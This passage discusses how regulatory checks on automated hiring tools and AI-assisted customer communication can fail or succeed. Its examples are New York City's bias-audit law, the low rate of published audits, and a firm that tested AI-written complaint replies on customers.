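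A check can also cause delay and paperwork without making anyone safer. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and employers must publish the results. Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) looked for these audits on the websites of 391 employers and found only 18. The law lets employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, so the researchers couldn't tell which of the others were breaking it. In December 2025, state auditors reported finding at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city's own check had found one.

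Even an employer that obeys the law may learn little about whether its tool works, because the audit compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. A tool that chose applicants at random would do very well on the audit, but it would be useless for finding good employees and unfair to the best applicants.

The comparison is still useful because it can reveal a large gap that nobody knew about. But a regulator who wants to know whether people are better off has to ask for evidence about what happened to them. One firm in the FCA's examples used AI to improve its replies to customers' complaints. Before sending any, it showed the new wording to a sample of customers, who found it clearer. This was a small test of a low-risk product, but it measured what the firm wanted to improve. Other firms had assumed that customers would understand what their AI wrote.
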